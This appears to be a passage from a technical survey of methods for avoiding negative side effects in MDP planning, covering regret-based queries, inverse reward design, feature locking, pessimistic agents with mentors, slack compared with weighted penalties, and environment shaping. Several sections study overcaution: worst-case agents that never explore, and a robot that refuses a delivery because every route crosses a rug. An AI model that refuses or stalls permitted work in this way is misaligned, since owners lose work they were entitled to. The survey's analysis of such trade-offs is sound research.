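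*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares worst-case and regret-based planning when the planner can ask a user about an uncertain reward. Worst-case policies were much quicker to compute, but regret-based policies did far better when judged by their true regret. This supports using regret when mistakes in either direction are tolerable. The support is weaker when one kind of mistake injures someone, because regret puts wasted steps and harm on the same scale.

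Regret is also harder to compute when the transitions are uncertain. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an exact method for independent uncertainties. For uncertainties that depend on each other, as with the sloping floor, it proposes planning over sequences of several steps. Longer sequences improve the solution but take more computation. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) shows that choosing each action to minimise the immediate maximum regret does not reliably minimise the maximum regret of the whole plan.

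A robust MDP still averages over chance within each model. If $q=0.5$, it treats route C, which takes either 18 or 30 steps, the same as a route that always takes 24. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use a measure that gives bad luck more weight. For a random cost $z$, the entropic risk measure is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\ln E\big[e^{\beta z}\big]$$

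As $\beta$ approaches 0, the measure becomes the ordinary average, which is 24 steps for route C. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 25.7, and with $\beta=1$ it is 29.3, close to the worst outcome. Santos and colleagues search for policies by simulating possible futures, and they test the method on several kinds of task, including multi-objective ones. But the measure doesn't protect against a wrong model, because it uses that model's probabilities.

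A planner can also apply the worst case to the objectives, by choosing the route whose lowest objective score is highest. The lowest scores of the three routes are −20, −14 and −18, so this rule selects route B without any weights or priority order. However, the choice depends on the units. If different units made the penalties 200, 120 and 0, the rule would select route C.

Grand-Clément shows that this rule always has at least one Pareto-optimal solution if the set of achievable scores is closed and bounded, but it may also have dominated solutions. In his example, a policy with scores of 1 and 1 ties with a policy with scores of 1 and 2, because only the lowest score counts. Choosing the tied policy with the highest total rules out dominated solutions, and amounts to a strict lexicographic order with the worst case first. A linear program can solve the worst-case problem if the objectives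 share known transitions, but the problem is NP-hard, even with two objectives, if each has its own transition function.

### Doubt about what the designer wanted

A reward function can also be unreliable in places where the designer never tested it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice hadn't thought of. A reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in all of her tests, so the robot can't conclude from hers that lava is harmless.

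Their method assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment $\tilde M$. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice chose, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the behaviour they produce in training. The probability that $w$ is the true set of weights is then

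$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $\beta$ reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. The denominator $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function she could have chosen.

The formula gives no information about lava because no training trajectory crosses it. The lava feature is therefore zero in both the numerator and the denominator, so its weight affects neither. The robot becomes more certain about grass and dirt, but it remains as unsure about lava as before if its prior belief about lava was independent of its beliefs about the other two.

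Calculating $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore either sample a limited number of these functions or treat Alice's reward function as a set of demonstrations. In the second approach, the robot works out how it would behave in training, pretends that Alice demonstrated this behaviour $\beta$ times, and infers the reward from the demonstrations.

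The robot then avoids states whose reward is very uncertain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of each trajectory. The choice matters for the same reason as rectangularity. Suppose the owner minds dirt on one of two rugs, but the robot doesn't know which. The worst case for a path over both rugs is one spoiled rug if the robot considers the whole trajectory, but two if it considers each state separately.

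Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland, where the training map had no lava but the test map did. A robot that followed the reward literally drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design went around it. In another test, one sensor registered some squares as grass and another registered them as the target. The literal robot went to these squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors registered as one. In two of the four versions of the environment, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. In the other two, it had only raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that inverse reward design did substantially better than following the reward literally.

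These results depend on the designer's reward working well in training. If Alice's reward had handled grass badly during training, the robot would have become confident about the wrong weight. The robot may also avoid a harmless new doormat for the same reason it avoids lava. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that the method doesn't scale to large, complex settings, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

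### Locking whatever is in doubt

Instead of avoiding the doormat forever, the robot could ask whether it may move it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh proposed a way to do this in 2018 and extended it in 2020. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

1. The robot's model marks the features that the user might not want it to change, such as the state of a rug or the position of a chair. The robot treats them all as locked.
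2. It looks for a policy that completes the task without changing any locked feature, and follows that policy if it exists.
3. If no such policy exists, the robot asks a person about up to $k$ features, which it selects using regret. It unlocks those that it may change and plans again.
4. If the side effects turn out to be unavoidable, it stops.

An invented example shows how a robot can use regret to rank its questions. One route takes 10 steps and dirties a rug, another takes 14 and moves a chair, and a third takes 18 and changes nothing. If the robot doesn't ask, it has to take the third route, which may be 8 steps longer than necessary.

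Suppose it can ask one question. If it asks about the rug and the answer is yes, it takes the best route. If the answer is no, it takes 18 steps when 14 might have been acceptable, so the maximum regret is 4. If it asks about the chair and the answer is no, it takes 18 steps when 10 might have been acceptable, so the maximum regret is 8. It should therefore ask about the rug.

The 2020 extension determines whether side effects are unavoidable by treating this as a set-cover problem. In general terms, the robot looks for a small group of features such that every policy that completes the task changes at least one of them. If the person does not allow it to change any of them, the robot has no safe policy and can stop asking. For example, if every route crosses the rug and the person says the robot may not cross it, the robot does not need to ask about anything else.

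According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, both versions assume that side effects are irreversible, always follow from the same actions and are visible to the robot. Like strict approval feedback, a lock doesn't distinguish mild from severe harm.

Their main objection is that the method doesn't suit tasks where some harm is unavoidable and the agent should finish while causing as little as possible. A robot that refuses to deliver a box because every route crosses a corner of the rug would annoy most owners. But stopping is reasonable when the harm is serious and irreversible. For milder harm, the robot could report that it has no harmless route and ask how much harm the owner would accept. A planner with slack or a limit can use the answer.

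### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Locks protect only the features that someone has marked. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent meant to avoid failures that its designers can't specify in advance. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, whose predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, and updates each model's probability by Bayes' rule as it observes the world.

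At each step $t$, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It calls on this set, $\mathcal M_t^{\beta}$, to choose a policy for the worst case:

$$\pi_t^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}(h_{<t})$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and only the third predicts disaster if the robot crosses the rug. With $\beta=0.8$, the agent keeps the first two models and may cross. With $\beta=0.9$, it also keeps the third and has a reason to go around it.

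Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The agent lets the mentor choose the next action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

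Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- The value of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's.
- The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls towards zero.
- For any event in a chosen complexity class, a suitable set of models and a high enough $\beta$ make it as likely as the designer wants that the agent will never be the first to cause that event.

The third result doesn't require the designer to describe the event. It can hold because the agent may consider a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, this model and the true one predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent keeps the zero-reward model in its set and has a strong reason not to cause the event.

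By the same reasoning, $\beta$ may have to be very close to 1. If the pessimistic model starts out a thousand times less probable than the true one, it may end up with a probability of only about 0.001. The agent is then certain to keep it only if $\beta$ is about 0.999 or higher. But with $\beta$ that high, the agent also has to keep many other unlikely models, some of which may predict disaster from harmless actions.

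The guarantee covers only unprecedented events, and an event is no longer unprecedented once the mentor has caused it. If the mentor once pushes a box over a rug, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The guarantee is therefore more useful for catastrophes that no sensible mentor would cause than for everyday side effects, which people cause too. The results also assume that the agent's world models include the true world and that its mentor models include the real mentor. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is intractable in general and hope that approximations will preserve its properties.

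### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Worst-case planners may do too little to be useful. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Santos and colleagues describe a robot that should explore three rooms but might be damaged beyond repair on its way into one of them. A sufficiently cautious robot keeps moving between the other two rooms and never explores the third.

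One reply is that designers can reduce the caution by shrinking the uncertainty set or lowering $\beta$, but this helps only if they can tell how much caution the task needs. Cohen and Hutter have a stronger reply for their own agent, which eventually does at least as well as its mentor. But this guarantee applies only in the limit, and it doesn't limit how long an owner would have to answer questions before the robot became useful. Asking about whatever most reduces regret should help sooner, provided the robot can identify the few facts that matter.

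Cohen and Hutter also argue that many robust planners aren't cautious enough. These planners need approximate transition probabilities for every state, including the failures they are supposed to avoid, and an agent can learn the probabilities for failures only by observing them. A robot that has never pushed a box near a staircase has no data on how often the box falls. If its designers still give it a narrow uncertainty set for those pushes, the worst case it plans for may not include the fall.

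Asking a person has a similar weakness. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. They therefore rely on the mentor to choose actions, not to spot dangerous plans. An owner who always carries boxes around the rug could still approve a long list of planned moves without noticing that the ninth one crosses it.

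## Whether weights can do the work of a priority order

A planner can combine a task reward with a side-effect penalty by ranking them in a priority order or by weighting the penalty. A weight can't always reproduce the policy that a priority order gives, but the exceptions are narrower than they first appear. If a weight always could, the only question would be which number an owner finds easier to set.

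### No weight selects route B

Suppose the owner sets a weight $w$, the number of extra steps the robot should take to avoid one unit of penalty. The planner then minimises the number of steps plus $w$ times the penalty.

| Route | Weighted cost | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.4$ | $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10+20w$ | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| B | $14+12w$ | 17.6 | 18.8 | 20 |
| C | $18$ | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Route B's weighted total is no higher than route A's only if $14+12w\le10+20w$, which requires $w\ge1/2$. It is no higher than route C's only if $14+12w\le18$, which requires $w\le1/3$. No weight meets both conditions. The robot takes route A when $w$ is below 0.4 and route C when it is above 0.4.

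Yet B is the best single route with a slack of 4 steps. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums miss any solution in a concave part of the Pareto front. On a graph of steps against penalty, the straight line from A to C passes through 14 steps and a penalty of 10. B has a penalty of 12 for the same number of steps, so A or C beats it at every weight.

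*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a similar example. A taxi has three time intervals left before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. No weights make one ride in each the best choice, even though it is the most balanced.

### The 2015 counterexample

Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 that the optimal policy of a lexicographic MDP can be impossible to produce with any weighted sum. Their counterexample has two pairs of states, and in each state the agent can stay or move to the other state in the pair. The rewards below reproduce the argument, with zero slack, and depend on where the agent ends each step.

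| State | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 | Objective ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Staying always earns reward on the objective ranked first in the current state, so the ranked planner stays everywhere. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1, staying is optimal in both state 1 and state 2 only if $2w_1=w_2$, so $w_1$ must be 1/3. For states 3 and 4, $w_1$ must be 2/3, so no single pair of weights makes staying optimal in all four states.

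Letting the weights change with the state doesn't easily solve this. If the agent counted only the objective that its current state ranks first, then in state 2 it would give up 1 unit now to collect 2 units per step in state 1.

The proof relies on states that rank the objectives in opposite orders, so it doesn't show that weights fail when one strict order applies everywhere. In a finite model with one such order, a large enough weight on the top objective always works, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to separate. On the three routes, any $w$ above 0.4 has the same effect as ranking the rug strictly first, and any $w$ below 0.4 has the same effect as ranking speed first.

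### Each slack has a matching weight

Route B is the best choice for a slack of 4 only if the robot must always take the same route. If it may randomise, it does better by tossing a coin between A and C, and that policy does have a matching weight. For two objectives, planning with slack is a linear program, and the theory of linear programming guarantees a number $\mu\ge0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, such that the optimal policy also minimises

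$$C_2^{\pi}(s_0)+\mu\big(C_1^{\pi}(s_0)-C_1^{*}(s_0)-\delta\big)$$

The lowest task cost $C_1^{*}$ and the slack $\delta$ are the same for every policy, so if $\mu$ is positive, the optimal policy minimises $C_1^{\pi}+wC_2^{\pi}$ with $w=1/\mu$.

On the three routes, the lowest expected penalty is $20-2.5\delta$ for any slack $\delta$ from 0 to 8. Each extra step of slack lowers it by 2.5, so $\mu=2.5$ and $w=0.4$. At that weight, routes A and C both have a weighted total of 18, as does every mix of the two.

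The weight therefore determines the right routes but not how often to take each one. The robot should take route C on one trip in eight with a slack of 1 and on seven trips in eight with a slack of 7, but the matching weight is 0.4 in both cases. At that weight the routes tie, and an ordinary planner would always take the same one. At 0.39 or 0.41 there would be no tie. Miura and colleagues conclude that methods that look for deterministic policies, including weighted sums, can't find the optimal policy in such cases.

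This gap shrinks when the robot has many small choices to make. In the earlier corridor with many rugs, if no two detours avoid the same amount of penalty per extra step, a well-chosen weight selects the same detours as the best policy with slack, except for the one detour that the policy with slack takes only some of the time.

A bigger practical problem is that the weight that matches a given slack changes from room to room. In the original room, a weight of 0.5 and a slack of 8 both select route C. Suppose that in a second room the fastest route has a penalty of 100 and the only clean route takes 30 extra steps. With the same weight, the robot takes the detour, because it would accept up to 50 extra steps to avoid that penalty, but the same slack doesn't allow the detour on every trip.

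### Limits on the average and limits on every trip

The coin toss keeps the average trip within the slack, but an owner may want every trip to be acceptable. Peng and colleagues distinguish these two goals. Let $\mathbf R$ be the totals for one trip and $W$ a function that scores them. A planner can maximise the score of the average totals, $W(E[\mathbf R])$, or the average score of the trips, $E[W(\mathbf R)]$.

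Suppose a trip scores 1 if it takes at most 14 steps and has a penalty of at most 12, and 0 otherwise. The coin toss between routes A and C averages 14 steps and a penalty of 10, and a single trip with those totals would score 1. But route A always exceeds the penalty limit and route C always exceeds the step limit, so every trip chosen by the coin toss scores 0, while every trip on route B scores 1.

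With a weighted sum, the two goals are the same, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. An owner who wants every trip to meet both limits therefore needs a different kind of score. To maximise it, the planner has to keep track of the totals so far, $\mathbf r$, and the number of steps left, $t$. Without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s,\mathbf r,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V\big(s',\ \mathbf r+\mathbf R(s,a),\ t-1\big),\qquad V(s,\mathbf r,0)=W(\mathbf r)$$

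Peng and colleagues round the totals to a grid to keep the number of cases manageable. They prove that the result is close to optimal if $W$ is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. A hard limit isn't smooth, because one extra step can change the score from 1 to 0. The algorithm can still run with a hard limit, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

### When preferences need more than one number

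A separate question is whether any single number, weighted or not, can represent what an owner wants. Expected utility theory answers it by looking at preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences match the expected value of a single number exactly when they meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries.
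- **Transitivity:** if $p$ is at least as good as $q$, and $q$ is at least as good as $r$, then $p$ is at least as good as $r$.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mix of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$.

Hausner showed in 1954 what happens without continuity. The preferences then match the expected value of a vector, and the person compares vectors lexicographically.

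Suppose $p$ is a trip of 10 steps, $q$ is a trip of 18 steps and $r$ is an injury. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which a gamble between $p$ and $r$ is just as good as $q$. Someone who rejects the gamble at every probability of injury above zero violates continuity, so no single number can represent their preferences.

Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition Safety First. It holds for an unsafe outcome $o^{\dagger}$ if, for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes and every $\varepsilon>0$,

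$$\varepsilon\,o^{\dagger}+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q$$

Here $\prec$ means "is worse than". If preferences among safe lotteries are continuous and the person isn't indifferent between all of them, two numbers per outcome are enough to represent the person's preferences. A safe outcome $o$ has utility $(0,u'(o))$ and the unsafe outcome has utility $(-1,0)$. The expected value of the first entry is the probability of safety minus 1, so the person compares safety first and considers the task only when the lotteries are equally safe.

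To apply this to an MDP, they add a memorylessness condition: past events don't affect preferences about the future, unless an event has already settled the outcome. If $e$ is an event that doesn't end the task and $\tau$ is everything that follows, the utility is

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the trip is safe. If the robot earns a task reward of 10 and then has a 10% chance of an accident, the reward counts as 9. Most earlier lexicographic models add up each objective separately, so they have no such factor.

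Few everyday side effects meet the Safety First condition. An owner who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a dirty rug to save an hour is willing to trade some risk to the rug for time. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where no trade is possible, and that these may be less common in practice. Their condition also makes all unsafe outcomes equally bad, so a designer couldn't use it to treat an injury as worse than a broken vase.

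Their theorem doesn't support slack either. Limiting an expected total gives a constrained MDP, and the resulting preferences violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the owner wants the lowest penalty with an average of at most 14 steps. The owner prefers route B to route C, because C breaks the limit. A coin toss between B and route A gives an average of 12 steps and a penalty of 16, while a coin toss between C and A gives an average of 14 steps and a penalty of 10. Both mixes respect the limit, so the owner now prefers the one with C. This reversal may be reasonable for an owner who budgets the robot's time over a whole week, but it doesn't fit either form of expected utility.

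The theorem concerns preferences that apply in any environment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. In the earlier example, where an hour-long detour prevents one accident per 10,000 trips, any weight above 10,000 hours per accident makes the planner take the detour. If the difference in risk were ten times smaller, the weight would have to be ten times larger. So although each finite environment has a large enough weight, no single weight is large enough for all of them.

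If the choices are continuous, every weight can fail to reproduce a strict priority order, even in one environment. Suppose that cutting a corner by $x$ metres saves $x$ seconds and adds a collision risk of $0.01x^2$. A planner with a weight of $\lambda$ seconds per collision minimises $-x+0.01\lambda x^2$, so it cuts the corner by $50/\lambda$ metres. A larger weight reduces the cut but never eliminates it, whereas a planner that ranks safety strictly first doesn't cut the corner at all.

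### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise reward, which they define as one number per time step. They say that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk. They consider multi-objective methods to be solutions to special cases, and say that such solutions usually don't generalise.

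Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, a vector with only one entry. They argue that weights miss concave parts of the Pareto front and that no single number can represent a lexicographic order. An agent that learns about each objective separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for each round pebble it collects and might learn to persuade people to help, or even build a company. Vamplew and colleagues regard this as a safety warning, because unrestricted pursuit of one simple reward can do great harm.

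The argument about concave fronts counts against weighted sums, but not against all single-number objectives. If the planner minimises the number of steps plus 0.02 times the square of the total penalty, the three routes score 18, 16.88 and 18, and the robot takes route B. If the penalty builds up along the way, the state has to include the total so far. The argument about lexicographic order is stronger, but it applies only to owners who reject every trade-off.

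Silver and colleagues also note that a designer can, in principle, choose a reward that produces any given behaviour. In the four-state example, a reward for staying would be enough. But the designer would already have to know the right policy, which the planner is supposed to find. Their hypothesis concerns the abilities that emerge when an agent maximises a reward. They distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent all goals and is more relevant to side effects.

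Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments. They propose that the agent compute policies for many trade-offs and that an overseer choose one and review the results, because people rarely specify the right trade-off at the first attempt. If the owner complains about the rug, an agent with separate objectives can explain that it crossed the rug to save 8 steps, whereas an agent with a single reward can report only that the route scored highest. These are good reasons to keep the task reward and the penalty separate, but they don't show that a priority order is better, because a planner can keep the two separate and still use weights to choose a policy.

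### A direct test of slack against a weight

The 2022 paper by Saisubramanian and colleagues compares the two approaches in the box-pushing and driving domains. The weighted planner was an adapted version of relative reachability with penalty weight $\beta$. The original method relies on assumptions that don't hold in their setting, so they calculated the deviation from a model of side effects that the agent had learned from random queries. They tried $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training.

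With the learned model, the weighted planner did poorly no matter how many queries the agent made, while the planner with slack did well after 500 queries. But with a perfect model of side effects, the weighted planner did much better and sometimes came close to the agent that knew all the penalties in advance.

These results suggest that the weighted planner was more sensitive to errors in the learned penalties. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that the effect of a weight depends on the size of the penalties, while a slack planner's choice depends only on which of the allowed policies has the lowest penalty. With a weight of 0.8 and correct penalties, the robot takes route C, but if the learned penalties are all scaled down to less than half their true size, it takes route A. With a slack of 8, it takes route C in both cases, because scaling all the penalties down doesn't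 change which route has the lowest penalty.

The results don't show that weights are unsuitable in general, and the weighted planner's success with a perfect model is evidence that they aren't. Saisubramanian and colleagues kept $\beta$ below 1 because the task had priority, but a weight below 1 doesn't ensure that priority by itself, since its effect depends on the units of the penalty. A larger weight might have compensated for penalties that were too low. Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared the two planners on harm but not on task cost, so the weighted planner may have caused more harm partly because it gave up less time.

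The slack planner may have had an advantage too. If its slack estimate used the true list of harmful actions, the estimate already reflected how long a harmless route would take, while the weighted planner had no comparable information. The researchers who proposed the slack method also adapted and tuned the competing method, relative reachability. They replaced its central part, the deviation measure, so the test provides little evidence about the original method.

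A more informative experiment would give both planners the same learned penalties, with errors of known size. Each method's developers would tune it in one set of rooms, over the full range of slacks or weights, without access to the true penalties. They would then fix one slack and one weight and test both planners in new rooms, recording task cost and true harm for each trip and on average. If the weighted planner's trade-offs were as good as the slack planner's in the new rooms, choosing between slack and weights would be mostly a matter of convenience. If the weighted planner did worse as the errors grew or the rooms changed, owners would have a practical reason to prefer slack.

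## When the model has no feature for the side effect

Slacks and weights are useful only if the penalty distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones. A learned penalty can depend only on features in the agent's state description. If that description leaves out the type of surface, a robot can't learn to keep its box off the rug, however much feedback it gets. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that updating the policy, locking features and penalising deviations from a baseline all rely heavily on the state description. Some researchers therefore argue that a person should change the room instead of trying to teach the robot.

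### How feedback becomes contradictory

Suppose the robot learns its penalty from a single feature, which records whether it is pushing the box. It asks a person about eight pushes, two on the rug and six on bare floor. The person gives a penalty of 4 for each push on the rug and 0 for the others. All eight examples have the same feature value, so the robot has two penalties of 4 and six of 0 for the same input.

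The robot could learn the average penalty, which is 1, the most common answer, which is 0, or the largest, which is 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a similar conflict in agents that can't fully observe their state, and say that the way the agent combines the answers affects how sensitive it is to side effects. In this example, however, none of the three rules protects the rug. If every step on the three routes from the earlier example is a push, the totals are as follows:

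| Route | Pushes | True penalty | Learned from the average | Learned from the largest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 14 | 56 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 18 | 72 |

The learned penalty makes the clean route look the most harmful because it has the most pushes. Route A is best for both the task and the learned penalty, so the robot takes it whatever the slack or weight. If the robot instead learns the most common answer, all three penalties are zero and it still takes the fastest route. Collecting eight thousand answers would make the average more precise, but it would still be wrong.

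### Tests with features removed

Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their 2022 feedback tests after removing the features that caused the harm. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type, so the random forest learned only from whether the robot was pushing the box. In driving, they removed puddles and pedestrians and left only the car's speed. They tested both human feedback and exploration in a simulator. In both domains, the agent learned less well and was less able to avoid harm without the missing features.

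The forms of feedback should fail in somewhat different ways. Exact penalties, exploration and approval all give the forest a mixture of harmful and harmless examples to average, though approval uses a fixed penalty. Corrections and demonstrations could also teach the robot a false rule about direction. If the owner tells the robot to turn left at the edge of the rug, the correction also makes turning left look safer everywhere else, because the forest can't distinguish that square from any other.

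The car has a better chance than the robot, because driving slowly never splashes anyone. It can therefore learn that high speed is sometimes harmful, but not where. Suppose a trip has 20 moves, three of them through puddles, and each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. With a slack of 3, a car that can detect puddles slows down for all three. A car that can't detect them might pick three moves at random, which avoids 0.45 splashes on average. To be sure of avoiding all three, it has to drive slowly throughout, which doubles the cost of the trip.

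### Changing the environment instead

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) proposes that a person make small changes to the agent's surroundings. The owner of the box-pushing robot could move the rug or cover it with a protective sheet. The robot doesn't need to learn anything about rugs, and nobody has to return it to the manufacturer to have its model replaced. These changes can also eliminate harm that no policy could avoid in the original room, such as when a rug covers the whole floor.

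Amazon improved the performance of its warehouse robots by changing the layout, covering skylights to reduce glare, and repositioning air conditioning units. Environment shaping also changes the environment, but does so to reduce side effects.

The person and the robot share a description of the environment, such as a map, and neither needs the details of the other's model. The person has a finite list of possible changes, a cost for each and a tolerance for harm. The robot has a slack $\delta_A$ on its task. The algorithm works as follows:

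1. The robot plans for its task in the original environment and shares some sample trajectories.
2. The person works out the robot's policy from these trajectories and estimates the harm. If it is within the tolerance, the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the change that reduces the harm most after subtracting its cost. If making no change is best, the process stops.
4. The robot replans in the changed environment. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, it returns no trajectories and the person undoes the change.
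5. They repeat the process with the remaining changes, always starting from the original environment, and keep the version with the least harm.

For the third step, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the person inferred, $E$ the current environment and $\Psi(E,\omega)$ the environment after change $\omega$. If $H$ is the estimated harm, as a positive number, and $C$ is the cost of the change, the person maximises

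$$U(\omega)=H(\hat\pi,E)-H\big(\hat\pi,\Psi(E,\omega)\big)-C(E,\omega)$$

This formula assumes that the robot won't change its policy, so the robot has to replan before anyone can tell whether the change really works. The replanned policy $\pi'$ in the new environment $E'$ has to satisfy

$$V_1^{*}(s_0\mid E_0)-V_1^{\pi'}(s_0\mid E')\le\delta_A$$

where $E_0$ is the original environment. The limit always refers to the original task value, so repeated changes can't gradually make the robot slower.

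Suppose the owner can block access to the rug at a cost of 2 or cover it with a sheet at a cost of 4. Route A has a penalty of 20, and either change would remove it. Subtracting the cost of each change gives the barrier a score of 18 and the sheet 16, so the owner tries the barrier first. The robot would now have to take route C, which is 8 steps longer. The slack is only 4, so the robot reports that it can't complete the task in time. The owner then replaces the barrier with the sheet, and the robot takes route A again without dirtying the rug.

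With a slack of 8, the owner would keep the barrier, because it prevents all the harm and the robot stays within its limit. The robot would then take 8 extra steps on every trip to save the owner 2 units on a sheet. The utility formula doesn't include the robot's time, so only the slack limits the extra steps.

The formula also requires the harm and the cost of a change to be in the same units. The owner has to decide how much dirt on the rug justifies buying a sheet, even though one reason for using slack was to avoid putting a price on dirt.

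### Changes that leave the policy intact

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call a change policy-preserving if the robot's policy stays the same afterwards. If the person changes only features that don't affect the policy, the robot solves exactly the same planning problem before and after the change. It therefore finds the same policy, provided it always breaks ties the same way, and needs no slack.

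The robot's model has no feature for the rug. This made learning impossible, but it helps here because the owner can move the rug without affecting the robot's plan. If the model included the rug, the robot might respond by choosing another route.

Policy-preserving changes can differ in how much protection they give. If the owner moves the rug away from the robot's current path, the robot no longer dirties it, but another policy within the slack might cross the rug in its new place. Removing or covering the rug prevents the harm under every policy within the slack. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call such a change robust.

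The algorithm guarantees only that the final environment is no more harmful than the original and that the robot can still complete its task within the slack. The harm may still exceed the owner's tolerance if no change on the list can reduce it enough, or if the changes that would do so cost more than the harm they prevent.

### Tests of environment shaping

In a box-pushing test, a robot on a 15-by-15 grid incurred a penalty of 5 for pushing the box over a rug or knocking over a vase. Its state contained its coordinates and whether it was pushing the box. The robot had no slack, meaning it could not accept a worse result on its assigned task to reduce side effects. Of the 24 possible changes to the environment, which included moving the vase, removing the rug and covering it with a sheet, only blocking access to the rug and the vase could alter the robot's policy.

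After at most five sample trajectories, the algorithm found a policy-preserving change that avoided all the harm, even when every path to the goal in the original room was harmful.

The algorithm can reduce the number of changes the person has to try by discarding the more expensive of any two that produce similar environments. When it was limited to three changes, this worked about as well as considering all of them. After 50 or 100 trajectories, it tried three changes instead of six.

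A small sample can miss rare harm. If the robot slips onto the rug on one trip in twenty, five sample trips have a 77% chance of showing no problem, while 100 trips have less than a 1% chance. This may be why the algorithm tried more changes when it had more trajectories.

The test included a robot that learned from approval instead, using up to 500 answers. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that it couldn't reduce the harm, because its state lacked the necessary features and avoiding the harmful actions broke the limit on its task. But this comparison strongly favours shaping. The simulated person had a complete model of the harm and a list of effective remedies, while the robot lacked the relevant feature and wasn't allowed to take a longer route. The test shows that the algorithm can select a good change once someone has identified the problem.

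In the driving test, a car crossed a 25-by-15 grid with potholes. The penalty for driving fast over a pothole was 2 if it was shallow and 5 if it was deep. The people in charge of the roads could lower the speed limit in a zone for 0.5 per pothole or fill potholes for 2 each. With a slack of 25% on the task, shaping avoided all the harm after ten trajectories when it considered every change. With a budget of four changes, it only reduced the harm.

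The slack mattered more here than the person's tolerance for harm, partly because of what the changes cost. A lower speed limit prevents the same harm as a filled pothole but costs less, so it scores higher in the utility formula. It also slows the car down, which the robot can accept only if it has enough slack.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein extend the formula to several cars by adding up the harm a change prevents for each car. They suggest lowering the speed limit on quiet roads and filling the potholes on busy ones. But with the costs in their test, lowering the limit would score higher on busy roads too, because adding cars increases both scores equally. The road authority would fill the potholes only if a lower limit took drivers beyond their slack, or if the authority counted drivers' lost time as a cost.

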